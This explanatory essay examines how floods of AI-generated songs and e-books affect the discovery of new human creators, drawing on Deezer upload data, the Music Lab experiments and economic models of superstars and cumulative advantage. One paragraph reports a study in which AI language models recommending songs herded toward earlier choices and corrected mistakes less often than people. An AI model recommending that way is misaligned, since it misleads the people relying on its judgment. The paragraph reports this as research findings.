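# Machine-generated content floods and the discovery of new human creators

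## Newcomers, attention and the rise in machine-made works

Discovery is how an unknown creator's work first reaches people and, if they like it, gains a lasting audience. Newcomers, who publish creative work without an established audience, depend on it most. They include a singer with a first single on a streaming service, a novelist with a first e-book, and an illustrator with a new account on an image site. There have always been more newcomers than the public had time for.

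Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or sound from a short written request, has cut the cost of making a publishable work to almost nothing. Music services receive tens of thousands of machine-made songs a day, and e-book releases have roughly tripled. A flood is a rise in the number of new works that far outpaces the attention available for them. A flood may make newcomers harder to discover, but the link is less direct than one might assume from upload counts.

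Deezer, a French music streaming service that publishes the most regular figures on AI music, counts a track as fully AI-generated when it comes entirely from a generative platform such as Suno or Udio, which turn a written prompt into a finished song. A track with some AI elements inside a wider human process is AI-assisted, and Deezer does not usually tag it. The record industry has proposed labels that draw the line differently. According to Smithsonian magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here*, the "AI-generated" label would cover a song with an AI lead vocal, while the "AI-assisted" label is for songs "created substantially by humans". If a songwriter writes the words and the tune and has a synthetic voice sing them, the song is therefore AI-generated under the industry's scheme but AI-assisted under Deezer's. Deezer's counts are more useful for studying discovery because they leave out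 such songs, whose writers are newcomers like any other.

### Three steps to an audience

A newcomer has to get through three steps. Strangers have to play, open or look at the work for the first time. Some of them have to keep it or pass it on, by saving the song, finishing the book or sending a link to a friend. Then that small group has to grow into an audience that comes back for the next work. If each step has a probability, the odds of being found are their product:

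$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{heard}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{heard}) \times P(\text{lasting audience} \mid \text{kept})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability takes the earlier step as given, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. If one factor falls and the others stay the same, the result falls by the same proportion. In an invented example, a song with a 10 percent chance of a first hearing, a 40 percent chance of being kept after that and a 5 percent chance of growing from there has an overall chance of 2 in 1,000. If only the first number is halved, the overall chance falls to 1 in 1,000, although the song is just as good.

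Experimental evidence supports the distinction between what people try and what they keep. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed data from Music Lab, a website where about 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 unknown pop songs and download the ones they liked. Only some visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song. Which song a visitor played depended on the appeal of its title, its position on the screen and, for those who could see it, the download count. Once visitors had heard a song, neither the appeal of its title nor other people's choices affected whether they downloaded it.

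Visitors who sampled many songs downloaded the same share of them as visitors who sampled few. This is some evidence that the second factor holds steady as choice grows, but these visitors had only 48 free songs to choose from on a research website, far fewer than in a catalogue of millions.

Krumme and colleagues then wrote the first step as a formula. The chance that the next play goes to song *i* is that song's share of the total pull of everything on offer:

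$$p_i = \frac{v_i(\alpha A_i + D_i)}{\sum_j v_j(\alpha A_j + D_j)}$$

Here *A* is the appeal of the title, *D* is the number of downloads so far, *v* is the visibility of the song's position, and α is a constant that sets the weight of appeal relative to downloads. The song's quality, *q*, means only the probability that a listener downloads it after hearing it. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* uses the same set-up for any number of songs, and *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) extends it to trial-offer markets in general, where customers try a product before buying it.

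A newcomer starts with no downloads, so only the title and the position can attract a first play. Every added work adds a term to the denominator, which lowers the newcomer's share. But each term is weighted by the work's visibility, *v*, so a million tracks placed where nobody looks have a *v* close to zero and add close to nothing. The quality term, *q*, does not appear in the formula. A flood therefore acts directly on the first of the three factors, and only to the extent that the new works appear where people look for something to try.

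Adding machine-made works does more damage to newcomers when first plays are already scarce. Suppose listeners make a fixed number of exploratory plays and spread them at random over all the unknown works. With an average of one play per work, about 63 percent of works get at least one. Doubling the number of works without adding plays lowers that to 39 percent. With an average of ten plays per work, the same doubling would still leave more than 99 percent of works with at least one play. Real plays are spread very unevenly, so the works least likely to be played are always in the first situation.

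Machine-made tracks could also weaken the other two factors. Listeners who can replace any pleasant song with a hundred similar ones may keep fewer of them, and musicians whose royalties shrink may give up before they find an audience. Both effects would require machine-made tracks to take a substantial share of all listening. The first factor is more vulnerable because few plays go to unknown songs, so diverting even a small share of listening could take away many of those plays.

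### Where first hearings come from

Bain & Company's *Music Discovery* reports that most US listeners in every age group find new songs through playlists made by streaming services, and that social media, films, television and games are also important. In survey figures from the data company Luminate, cited in RouteNote's *How are people discovering music?*, 44 percent of US respondents named friends and relatives, 43 percent AM/FM radio, 43 percent streaming services and 36 percent social media. The two rankings differ, but the top three sources in the Luminate survey are within a point of each other, and respondents could evidently name more than one.

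Friends can only recommend songs they have heard, and charts rank songs by the plays they already have. Neither can give a newcomer's song its first listeners, apart from the newcomer's own friends. Strangers mostly find newcomers through editors, who pick songs for playlists and radio shows, or through recommendation systems, which predict what a listener will like from what similar listeners have played. These systems have little to go on when a work has no audience data yet, which engineers call the cold start problem. Otherwise, newcomers depend on their own efforts, such as social media posts, and on the occasional listener who searches for unfamiliar music.

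Editors, recommendation systems and diggers all have to sort through unknown work, and doubling the amount could affect that sorting. Volume used to matter less to the public because the sorting came before release. Bain & Company describes a shift from a "one-to-many" model, in which radio, MTV and the big record stores decided what people heard, to a "many-to-many" one. A radio station had the same number of slots however many tapes came in the mail. On a streaming service nearly everyone gets in, and the sorting happens afterwards, in the same catalogue that listeners use.

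### A flood of works and a flood of listening

Deezer has run a detector for fully AI-generated music since January 2025. The series below comes from its launch notice (2025), *18% of all new music uploaded to streaming is fully AI-generated* (2025), a November filing (2025), *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), except for the January 2026 point, which comes from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

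| Date | Fully AI tracks per day | Share of daily uploads | Implied number of other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% | about 90,000 |
| April 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

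Machine-made tracks on Deezer increased ninefold in a year and a half. Everything else stayed between 90,000 and 100,000 tracks a day, so machine-made tracks account for nearly all the growth in new music there, and the total is now a little under twice what it was. The inputs are rounded and the June share is a peak, so small changes in the last column aren't meaningful. "Everything else" includes famous artists and AI-assisted songs as well as newcomers.

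In the latest figure, from October 2026, Wendel (2026) still put the intake at nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day in the Deezer announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Wendel also gave a total of more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, about ten million more than the daily rates add up to, perhaps because the detector also went back through older uploads.

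Deezer sells its detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to make the problem look large. But a competitor reports a similar problem. In AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, Oliver Schusser, a vice president at Apple Music, says more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service are "100% AI".

Fully AI-generated tracks make up a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. They get between 1 and 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and most are never streamed. Deezer judged up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload tracks, have bots play them and collect the royalties. If 85 percent is right, real people playing machine-made songs account for about 0.15 to 0.45 percent of Deezer's streams. Schusser put AI music's share of listening on Apple Music at under 0.5 percent, and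 in an open letter covered in 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*, Apple put it at significantly less than 1 percent of plays.

Fraudulent uploaders who rely on bots don't need real listeners, so much of the flood doesn't compete with newcomers for attention. But bot plays look like popularity, so on a service that failed to catch them, they would raise the *D* of machine-made tracks and make the next real listener more likely to hear those tracks.

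Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay artists according to their share of all streams on the service, which Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) calls a pro rata model. A track that nobody plays therefore doesn't reduce anyone else's pay. Even at the top of Deezer's range, where AI tracks get 3 percent of streams and a fraud filter removes 85 percent of those from the royalty pool, everyone else's share falls by less than half a percent. Without the filter it would fall by 3 percent, which is noticeable but unlikely to end a career.

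So the flood of machine-made works has not yet led to a similar rise in listening. This doesn't show that listeners have tried machine-made music and turned it down, because Deezer keeps every track it detects out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why listening is so low. In the terms of the formula, Deezer has deliberately set *v* near zero for half of its new uploads. The 1 to 3 percent figure reflects that policy, and Apple's number may also be affected by its own in-house detection. Listeners can't be relied on to filter by ear either. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Deezer, 97 percent of people could not tell the machine-made songs from the human one in a blind test. The test had only three songs, but it gives no support to the idea that people will reject a machine-made track once it reaches them.

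Some evidence about other services comes from Wendel (2026), who reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who moved from them to Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In the survey itself, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. Because these are different groups, the gap only roughly measures how many people are mistaken. One track is also a small part of a library that may hold hundreds. Still, the 57 percent figure shows that AI-generated music can reach many listeners even when it has a small share of streams.

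Any harm to newcomers has to come through listeners' search for unknown work. Deezer named this risk when it launched the detector, listing "reduced visibility for artists who rely on organic discovery" alongside fraud. Shares of total streams measure this risk poorly, because most streams go to songs that people already know, and newcomers would not have received those streams anyway. The relevant total is the much smaller number of plays that go to artists the listener has never heard of. If, for illustration, human newcomers together got 2 percent of all streams, machine-made songs with 0.45 percent would draw nearly a quarter as much listening as all the newcomers combined, while still looking negligible as a share of total streams. Measuring the effect properly would require a count of first plays of unknown tracks, split into human and machine-made, from a service that does not filter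 out the machine-made ones.

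## Cumulative advantage and superstar markets

Most listening goes to a small number of works that people already know, which leaves few plays for unknown artists. In 2023, before Deezer began counting machine-made uploads, Luminate found about 184 million tracks on streaming services. Roughly a quarter of them got no plays that year, and about 86 percent got 1,000 or fewer. Releases more than 18 months old, which the industry calls catalogue, made up nearly 73 percent of music consumption in the United States. New songs by famous acts took part of the rest, so newcomers had a good deal less than 27 percent.

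Superstar effects and cumulative advantage both help to explain this concentration. A superstar effect turns a small difference in talent or fame into a very large difference in earnings. Cumulative advantage is a process in which past success makes further success more likely, so it can make one of several equally good artists famous. A superstar effect can exist without this feedback if everyone knows who is best and buys that artist's work. Either can produce a winner-take-all market, in which a few sellers take most of the reward, but they have different consequences for a newcomer surrounded by machine-made songs.

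### Talent or a common culture

The economist Sherwin Rosen published the standard account of superstars in 1981, and another economist, Moshe Adler, published a rival one in 1985. Adler compares the two in a 2005 chapter, *Stardom and Talent*, which has the same title as his 1985 article.

Rosen's theory depends on differences in talent and a cheap way to copy performances. When singers could only perform live, even the best could fill only one hall a night, and lesser singers found audiences elsewhere. With recordings, every listener can hear the best singer for the same few dollars, and few people have a reason to buy the tenth best. A slightly better voice can then win most of the market. If several artists share the top level of talent, one of them still wins the market in Rosen's theory, but earns little because the others would undercut any price above cost.

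Adler retells an objection from the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, who argued that talent and copying are not enough to make anyone rich. Suppose there are two listeners, and each would pay up to $1 for singer A and up to $2 for the better singer B. Without recordings, each singer serves one listener, so A earns $1 and B earns $2. If copies cost nothing and B charges $1.50, each listener comes out 50 cents ahead. But A can charge 25 cents, leave each listener 75 cents ahead, and win them both. B can safely charge no more than $1, and two sales at that price bring in the same $2 as before. So something besides talent and copying has to keep listeners from leaving the star for a slightly worse singer whose lower price makes up for the difference.

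Adler argues that popularity itself can make an artist a star. Many artists have enough talent to be stars, and people enjoy music more when they know more about it. They learn by listening, by talking with friends and by reading about the artist, and the last two are much easier if the artist is already popular. So listeners first choose at random among equally good artists, one artist gets slightly more listeners by luck, and other listeners then switch to that artist. Because listeners know the unsuccessful artists' work less well, they tend to conclude that those artists were worse.

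Rosen's and Adler's theories disagree about whether a newcomer can compete with a star. If Rosen is right, an equally talented newcomer who charges slightly less can take the star's market. In Adler's theory a lower price doesn't help, because listeners would still have fewer friends to discuss the newcomer with and fewer magazine articles to read about them. Price matters even less on a subscription service, where an extra play costs the listener nothing, whoever made the song.

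Researchers have had trouble using market data to separate the effects of talent and luck. William Hamlen measured the harmonic quality of singers' voices and found that record sales rose with it, but that voice quality varied far more than sales did. This doesn't fit Rosen's theory that small differences in talent produce large differences in earnings. Günther Schulze replied that harmonic quality may not be what fans of rock or folk listen for. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the Queen Elizabeth piano competition, where the organisers draw the order of performance at random. The order affected the results, and pianists who placed well had more success afterwards. This is better evidence for luck because the order was unrelated to talent.

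Kee Chung and Raymond Cox showed that artists' success follows the distribution one would expect if each buyer were more likely to choose a record that had already sold well. They took this as support for Adler's theory, but Schulze objected that choices based on talent could produce the same pattern. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, proved a general version of that problem. Their simplest example is an urn with one black and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats, so an early run of black makes black more likely from then on. In a second process, someone picks a number *p* once at random between 0 and 1, then repeatedly tosses a coin that comes up black with probability *p*. The coin has no feedback, and its fixed probability plays the role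 of talent. Yet any sequence of colours is exactly as likely from the urn as from the coin. For example, the probability of two blacks in a row is one third in both cases.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues showed that for every model based on fixed differences between people, there is a model based on feedback that produces identical data. Researchers therefore cannot tell from sales records alone, however long, whether a star was better or luckier. They have to intervene in the market or run the same market more than once.

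### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) ran the same market many times. Its website, Music Lab, produced the download data in the previous section. The full experiment had 14,341 participants, most of them from Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers. The songs came from PureVolume, where bands posted their own music. The researchers drew 201 bands at random from about 1,000 that paid for premium pages and removed 51 that were already too well known. They wrote to the 133 they could reach, and 51 agreed to take part, but the screen had room for only 48. A student radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of the bands.

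Participants picked a song from a menu of 48, rated it from one to five stars while it played and could then download it. The researchers randomly assigned 20 percent of participants to an independent condition, which showed only the names of bands and songs. The rest went into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent condition to measure its quality, and compared the eight worlds to see how much its success depended on chance.

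The two experiments differed in the strength of the social signal. In the first, with 7,149 participants, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. In the second, with 7,192 participants, the worlds that showed counts listed the songs in a single column from most to least downloaded.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when all songs have equal shares, to 1, when one song has nearly everything. Their measure of unpredictability is the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Krumme and colleagues give the values, rounded here:

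| Experiment | Gini with counts | Gini without counts | Unpredictability with counts | Unpredictability without counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: random grid | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 2: ranked column | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

With 48 songs, the average market share is about 2.1 percent. In the ranked column, a typical song's share differed by about 1.3 percentage points from one world to another, which is more than half the average share, even though the groups were similar and heard the same music. In the independent condition, the difference was only 0.4 points. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

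Comparing the two strengths of signal gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within each experiment, because the experiments ran one after the other, from October 2004 to March 2005, and drew different participants. Women made up 36 percent of the first group and 74 percent of the second. The researchers doubted that this difference had much effect. Inequality without counts was also slightly lower in the second experiment, so the change in participants can't easily explain why inequality with counts was so much higher.

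All 48 bands in Music Lab were unknown, so the experiment shows how unequal results arise among artists who start level, but it doesn't test how they fare against famous acts. The researchers expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention. Visitors played few songs, even though they had come to a music site and the songs were free. The average visitor played between three and four, while the median visitor played one and downloaded nothing.

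### Does quality win in the end?

In a 2008 follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts showed people a song ranking that reversed the true order of popularity, so the least popular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real as people acted on it. The very best songs recovered over time, but participants downloaded less music overall than they did when the ranking was true.

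A song could recover because, as Krumme and colleagues found, download counts influenced only which songs people chose to play, so whether they downloaded a song after hearing it still reflected its quality. In their model, the titles of all 48 songs together attracted listeners about as strongly as 900 downloads in the grid, but only about 200 in the ranked column. Each world ended with roughly 1,000 downloads, so by then the titles accounted for nearly half of the total attraction in the grid but only about a sixth in the column.

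The researchers then extended the simulated ranked market from 2,500 listens to 100,000. Unpredictability fell from 0.012 to about 0.008, and downloads rose from 39 to 51 per 100 listens, because listeners were playing better songs more often. Inequality also rose, with the Gini coefficient increasing from 0.52 to 0.69.

Most tracks in a large catalogue never get enough plays for quality to make up for a bad start. A run of 100,000 listens spread over 48 songs gives each song about 2,000, but about 86 percent of tracks on streaming services got no more than 1,000 plays in 2023.

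How well mistakes get corrected also depends on who is choosing. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the Music Lab design with 13 AI language models instead of people. Each simulated visitor saw the titles of 48 new songs from Suno, chose four, read their lyrics without hearing any audio, and decided which to recommend. When the models could see earlier recommendations, their choices moved away from what the same models chose alone. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as among the human participants when the signal of others' choices was weak, and four times as large when it was strong. The models' mistakes were also less likely to be corrected later. A 2022 reanalysis of the human data by the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt found that later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal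 better than early ones did.

The comparison is rough, since only the human visitors heard real music. Newer models have also overtaken those it covers, and the more capable of the 13 herded less, with GPT-5 close to the human level. Still, if AI assistants start choosing songs for people, an early lead could matter more than it does now, and newcomers who miss it would have fewer chances to catch up.

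### Giving strangers an early success

Music Lab was an artificial market, so van de Rijt and three colleagues tested the same idea on working websites. In experiments that they published in 2014, they gave a small success to people or projects they had picked at random, and then counted what happened without further help. *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a release from University College London, gives these results:

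| Website | What the researchers gave | Later success measured | With the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | a donation | at least one more donation | 70% | 39% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | a "very helpful" rating | rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | an award for editors | another award within five months | 40% | 31% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | at least one more signature | 66% | 52% |

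On Kickstarter, the average number of later donations rose from 1.11 to 2.49. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) reports that the gaps lasted until the end of each study, though they were weaker on the petition site.

Additional early donations helped much less than the first. In another Kickstarter test that Healy describes, 32 percent of projects with no gift attracted a donor, compared with 74 percent of those with one early donor and 87 percent of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt and his colleagues concluded that cumulative advantage alone might not create extreme inequality between equally good projects.

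The petition result needed retesting because the difference in average later signatures (2.32 against 1.74) could have been due to chance. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) posted 400 petitions of their own about economic inequality and gave each 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at the start. Not counting people who signed several of the petitions, those that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, with about 150 early signatures producing one extra later signature.

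van de Rijt and colleagues had deliberately kept their signatures below the number that would put a petition on the site's front page or its "Popular" list. Visitors could see a bigger number, but more visitors didn't arrive because of it. On a music service, plays also influence what charts and recommendation systems show people, so a small lead can bring a larger audience as well as a better impression. The petition study leaves out what is probably the stronger part of the feedback for songs.

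The Kickstarter result is encouraging for newcomers, since a first supporter helps far more than a fifth. It is also useful to anyone with thousands of machine-made songs and a little money for promotion. If the first bit of promotion brings the largest return, they do best to spread the money across many songs, while someone with one album can get that return only once.

Popularity counts also change what newcomers make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) asked 1,008 people to choose a small black-and-white pixel image from a set of 12, change it and add the result to the set for the next person. The researchers ran 128 separate chains of 60 steps each, and in half of them people could see how often others had chosen each image. In those chains, success was more unequal (a Gini coefficient of 0.69 against 0.61) and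 the images were less varied. People also made smaller changes, more often extending an existing pattern and less often turning the image into something new.

Until about the 48th step, other people rated the images from the chains with visible counts as less creative and less attractive. The gap then narrowed and may have reversed, perhaps because smaller changes did less damage to images that were already good. Each image also left the set after 12 steps, however popular it was, whereas music catalogues keep their old hits, so newcomers compete with the successes of earlier decades.

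### A model of first listens

The economist Herbert Simon described a simple version of cumulative advantage in 1955, and *Continuum rich-get-richer processes* (2017) lists later uses of it, from links on the Web to the growth of software distributions. Applied to music, the model picks a work for each listen without regard to quality. With probability *a*, it picks a work that nobody has heard before. Otherwise it picks a work that someone has already heard, in proportion to its past listens, so a song with 200 listens is twice as likely to be picked as one with 100.

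After *T* listens, the number of works that have had a first hearing is on average *aT*. With 1,000,000 listens and *a* at 5 percent, that makes 50,000 works. It makes no difference whether 60,000 or 6 million are waiting, as long as the supply of unheard works doesn't run out. If listeners can't tell human works from machine-made ones, the human share of first hearings equals the human share of the unheard works:

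$$\text{human works heard} = aT \times \frac{H}{H+M}$$

Suppose listeners try 50,000 new works, chosen at random. If there are 50,000 human works and no others, all of them get a hearing. If 50,000 machine-made works are added, only about 25,000 human works do. With nine machine-made works for each human one, the number falls to about 5,000, even though the human works are no worse and the total amount of listening is the same.

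A first hearing is only the start, and in this model its timing matters enormously. A work that gets its first listen at position *s* in the sequence can expect this many by the end:

$$k \approx \left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^{1-a}$$

With the same numbers, a song that enters at listen 1,000 gets about 700 listens on average. A song that enters at listen 100,000 gets about nine, and one that enters halfway through gets about two. The earliest 1 percent of songs, 500 in all, get about 79 percent of all listens, while the latest half, 25,000 songs, get a little over 3 percent. About half of the songs that get a first listen never get a second.

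Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016), in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage*, found that the first work does even better than Simon's analysis suggests. Its excess is proportional to 1/*a*, so it grows as people explore less. They also found that the expected wait for a second listen is infinite, because a few works wait so long that the average has no limit. A work that enters at listen 100,000 still has about an even chance of getting its second listen before listen 207,000. Dodds and colleagues conclude that a new entrant has to break the mechanism to improve its odds. A musician does this by bringing in listeners from outside, through concerts, friends or social media.

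The model overstates how much an early lead matters. A song with four listens attracts four times as many new listens as a song with one, but the Kickstarter experiment found much weaker returns to extra donors. The model also leaves out forgetting, so old works never fade. Recent releases in the United States got about 27 percent of consumption in 2023, far more than the newest works get in the model, partly because famous artists release new songs and companies promote them.

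### Is the appetite for new works fixed?

The halving in the example depends on *a* staying at 5 percent. But *a* could change over time or in response to the flood, and the evidence covers only change over time.

Records from Last.fm, a service that logs what its users play, suggest that people explore less as their listening history grows. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013) found that the number of different songs in a listener's history grows more slowly than the number of plays. This pattern, called Heaps' law, can be written as *D = t^β*, where *D* is the number of different songs after *t* plays and *β* is less than 1. With a hypothetical *β* of 0.8, the first 1,000 plays would include about 250 different songs and the next 1,000 would add about 190. Users sometimes loaded their whole music library into Last.fm at once, which causes jumps in the data. *The dynamics of higher-order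 novelties* (2023) also found this law in Last.fm records, and the pattern varied much more between listeners than it did between writers using new words.

So a single fixed *a* is wrong for any one person, but it could still be roughly right for a whole service, where new users with short histories keep joining. The Last.fm figures also count songs that are new only to the listener, many of which are old hits that millions of people already know. The share of plays going to songs that nobody has heard must be smaller, and the 5 percent in the example is only an illustration.

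How *a* responds to supply matters more for newcomers, and neither study tested it. The formula from Krumme and colleagues gives a very different answer from Simon's. It sets aside no fixed share of plays for exploration, and every work, famous or not, competes with all the others for each play. Suppose unknown human works have 5 percent of the total pull and known works have the rest. If machine-made works arrive with as much pull as the unknown human ones, the human newcomers' share falls from 5 percent to 5 in 105, or about 4.8 percent. They lose less than a twentieth of their plays, instead of half as under Simon's formula, because the machine-made works take most of their listening from the hits.

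That formula fits a page where the visitor can see every song, as in Music Lab. Listeners don't browse a catalogue of 184 million tracks that way. Playlists, radio shows and recommendations have a limited number of places, and new uploads don't add more. A fixed *a* is therefore closer to how streaming works in the short run. If machine-made songs compete for those places on equal terms, the real loss is probably nearer to half than to a twentieth.

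Machine-made and human works often don't compete on equal terms. If a machine-made work is only a tenth as likely as a human one to get a first listen, *M* in the equation falls to a tenth of its value, and about 45,500 of 50,000 human works still get a first listen when they compete with 50,000 machine-made ones. Deezer doesn't recommend the machine-made tracks it detects, which has pushed that ratio close to zero.

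### What the theories predict for newcomers

If Rosen is right, the quality of the best machine-made songs matters more than the number of machine-made songs. A million songs slightly worse than the best human ones would take almost no listeners from the best human newcomers, because listeners choose the best songs. Middling artists would lose most, as they did when recordings replaced local performers. If the best machine-made songs became slightly better than the best human ones, they would take nearly the whole market at once. This all assumes that listeners know who is best, but they can't know how good an artist is if they have never heard them.

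In Adler's theory, luck decides which newcomers get the few places at the top. Machine-made acts reduce each newcomer's chance if people trying something new pick them as readily as human ones. But a star also needs a name that friends can discuss and magazines can write about. A thousand songs released under a thousand names give people little to talk about, while a synthetic singer with a consistent name and a life story could become a star. The theory therefore suggests that a few heavily promoted AI performers might harm newcomers more than a mass of anonymous tracks would, and that neither would threaten existing stars.

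Cumulative advantage makes anonymous machine-generated tracks more dangerous to new human artists, provided that listeners come across those tracks. Even without fans, the tracks can use up first listens and delay the human songs that do get one. In the Simon model, a song that gets its first listen at position 200,000 in the sequence of listens instead of 100,000 loses nearly half of its expected listening. The loss is largest for artists with no existing following.

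Flooding could also change who keeps trying. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in 1995 that the huge incomes of stars tempt too many people into the arts, where most will fail. Rosen doubted that this did much damage, because he thought people learn their odds quickly and leave when the odds are poor. Adler points out that artists who leave lose the enjoyment of making art, and nobody else gains it. Rosen's answer also assumes that failure is informative, but a singer learns something about a song if it gets 10,000 plays and no fans, and not if nobody plays it.

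## Why unproven talent is tried too rarely

Nobody can tell how good a newcomer is until people have heard, read or watched the work, and somebody has to spend money or time on that first showing. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) presents an economic model of who pays for these trials and why they fund too few. In the model, an industry tries too little new talent, gives too many places to mediocre performers and pays its proven stars more than their scarcity warrants.

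### Who pays for the audition

The MIT economist David Autor (2026) uses film studios to teach the model in lecture slides also titled *Superstars and Mediocrities*. A studio casts an unknown actor and spends $4 million on the film. If the actor turns out to be brilliant, every rival studio can see it too, and they bid up the wage for the actor's next film until it cancels out the whole advantage of hiring someone so good. The first studio has to match those bids. If the actor turns out to be dull, the first studio bears the loss alone.

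A studio in this position pays for its failures and earns nothing extra from its discoveries, so it will cast an unknown only if that one film is likely to be as good as a film with an available veteran.

Novices could pay for their own chance, since they collect the reward for being discovered, but few unknown actors have a million dollars or more to put up. They could instead promise to work cheaply for the same studio after a success, but in Terviö's model workers cannot commit themselves to long contracts.

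To see how many novices an industry should try, suppose performers of talent *θ\** are always available for a role. Giving the role to a novice costs some quality in the first film, because novices average only *θ̄*. If the novice proves better than *θ\**, they keep the role for *T* more films, and each of those is better by the difference. If not, the role goes back to a performer of talent *θ\**. At the efficient exit threshold, the talent below which a performer should leave, the loss and the expected gain are equal:

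$$\theta^* - \bar{\theta} = T \times E[\max(\theta - \theta^*, 0)]$$

*E* is the average over all novices, counting those below *θ\** as zero. A studio that can't keep the talent it discovers ignores the right-hand side. The threshold then drops to *θ\** = *θ̄*, and veterans keep working as long as they are at least as good as the average novice.

### Sixteen films

In Autor's example, talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, a film is exactly as good as its star, and a career lasts up to 16 films, the first as a novice. The efficient threshold for keeping a star is a talent of 80, because at that level the expected loss from trying a novice instead equals the expected gain. The novice's first film is 30 points worse on average. One novice in five turns out to be better than 80, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain over the next 15 films is 0.2 × 10 × 15, or 30 points.

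The industry has to try five novices to find one who stays. Those five make five films between them, and the one who stays makes 15 more, so novices hold 5 of every 20 places, or 25 percent. Veterans average 90 and novices average 50, so the industry as a whole averages 80. The threshold equals this average because replacing any performer below it with the usual mix of novices and veterans would raise the industry's average.

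When novices can't pay, the threshold is 50. Half of them stay, so for every 15 films a veteran makes, two novices make one each. Novices therefore hold 2 of every 17 places, or 11.8 percent, and average talent falls to 72.

| | Novices pay for their first film | Novices cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Exit threshold | 80 | 50 |
| Novices' share of places | 25% | 11.8% |
| Average talent | 80 | 72 |
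| What a novice pays | $1.5 million | nothing |
| Price of each point of talent | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Pay of the very best star, per film | $1 million | $4 million |
| Novice's expected career gain | nothing | $15 million |

A star's pay depends on the price of talent. If novices can't pay, a film with a novice of average quality 50 must bring in $80,000 per point of talent to earn back its $4 million cost. At that price, a star of talent 100 brings in $8 million and can demand the $4 million left after costs. If novices can pay, the weakest veteran worth keeping has a talent of 80, the price falls to $50,000 a point, and the same star can demand only $1 million.

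The star is equally good in both columns. Terviö argues on these grounds that high incomes in entertainment may come from how talent is revealed rather than from a real shortage of it. Autor also concludes that talent is costly to discover, not fundamentally scarce.

If a studio in the second column replaces an actor of talent 60 with a novice, its first film will be 10 points worse on average. But four in ten novices are better than 60, by 20 points on average, so the expected gain from trying one is 120 points over 15 films. The studio still loses by trying a novice, even though the industry benefits greatly, because the 120 points go to later employers, who pay the novice higher wages for them.

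### When half the novices are machines

Neither Terviö nor Autor deals with machine-made work. The following separate illustration uses the same numbers, but its proportions are invented. Suppose that half of the unknowns waiting for a trial are machine output with a talent of zero, and that nobody can tell which half in advance.

A random pick from the pool now has an expected talent of 25 instead of 50. If novices can't pay, the exit threshold also falls to 25. Of every eight trials, four go to machines, which fail, and four go to people. Three of those people have talent above 25 and stay for 15 more films each. The eight trials and 45 later films fill 53 places, of which human novices hold four, or 7.5 percent, down from 11.8 percent. Average talent falls from 72 to about 57.

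Weaker incumbents keep their places because the average replacement has become worse. A studio would once have dropped an actor with a talent of 30, because the average novice was a 50. Now the average novice is a 25, so the studio keeps the actor. Human novices are as good as before, but a studio that tries a novice is less likely to get a human.

The number of people who make a career barely changes. About 5.7 percent of places lead to a new human career, compared with 5.9 percent before. But a third of these people have a talent between 25 and 50 and would have had to leave in the market without machines, and the industry discovers about 36 percent fewer people with a talent of 80 or more. A count of successful newcomers could therefore look healthy even though many of the best were never tried.

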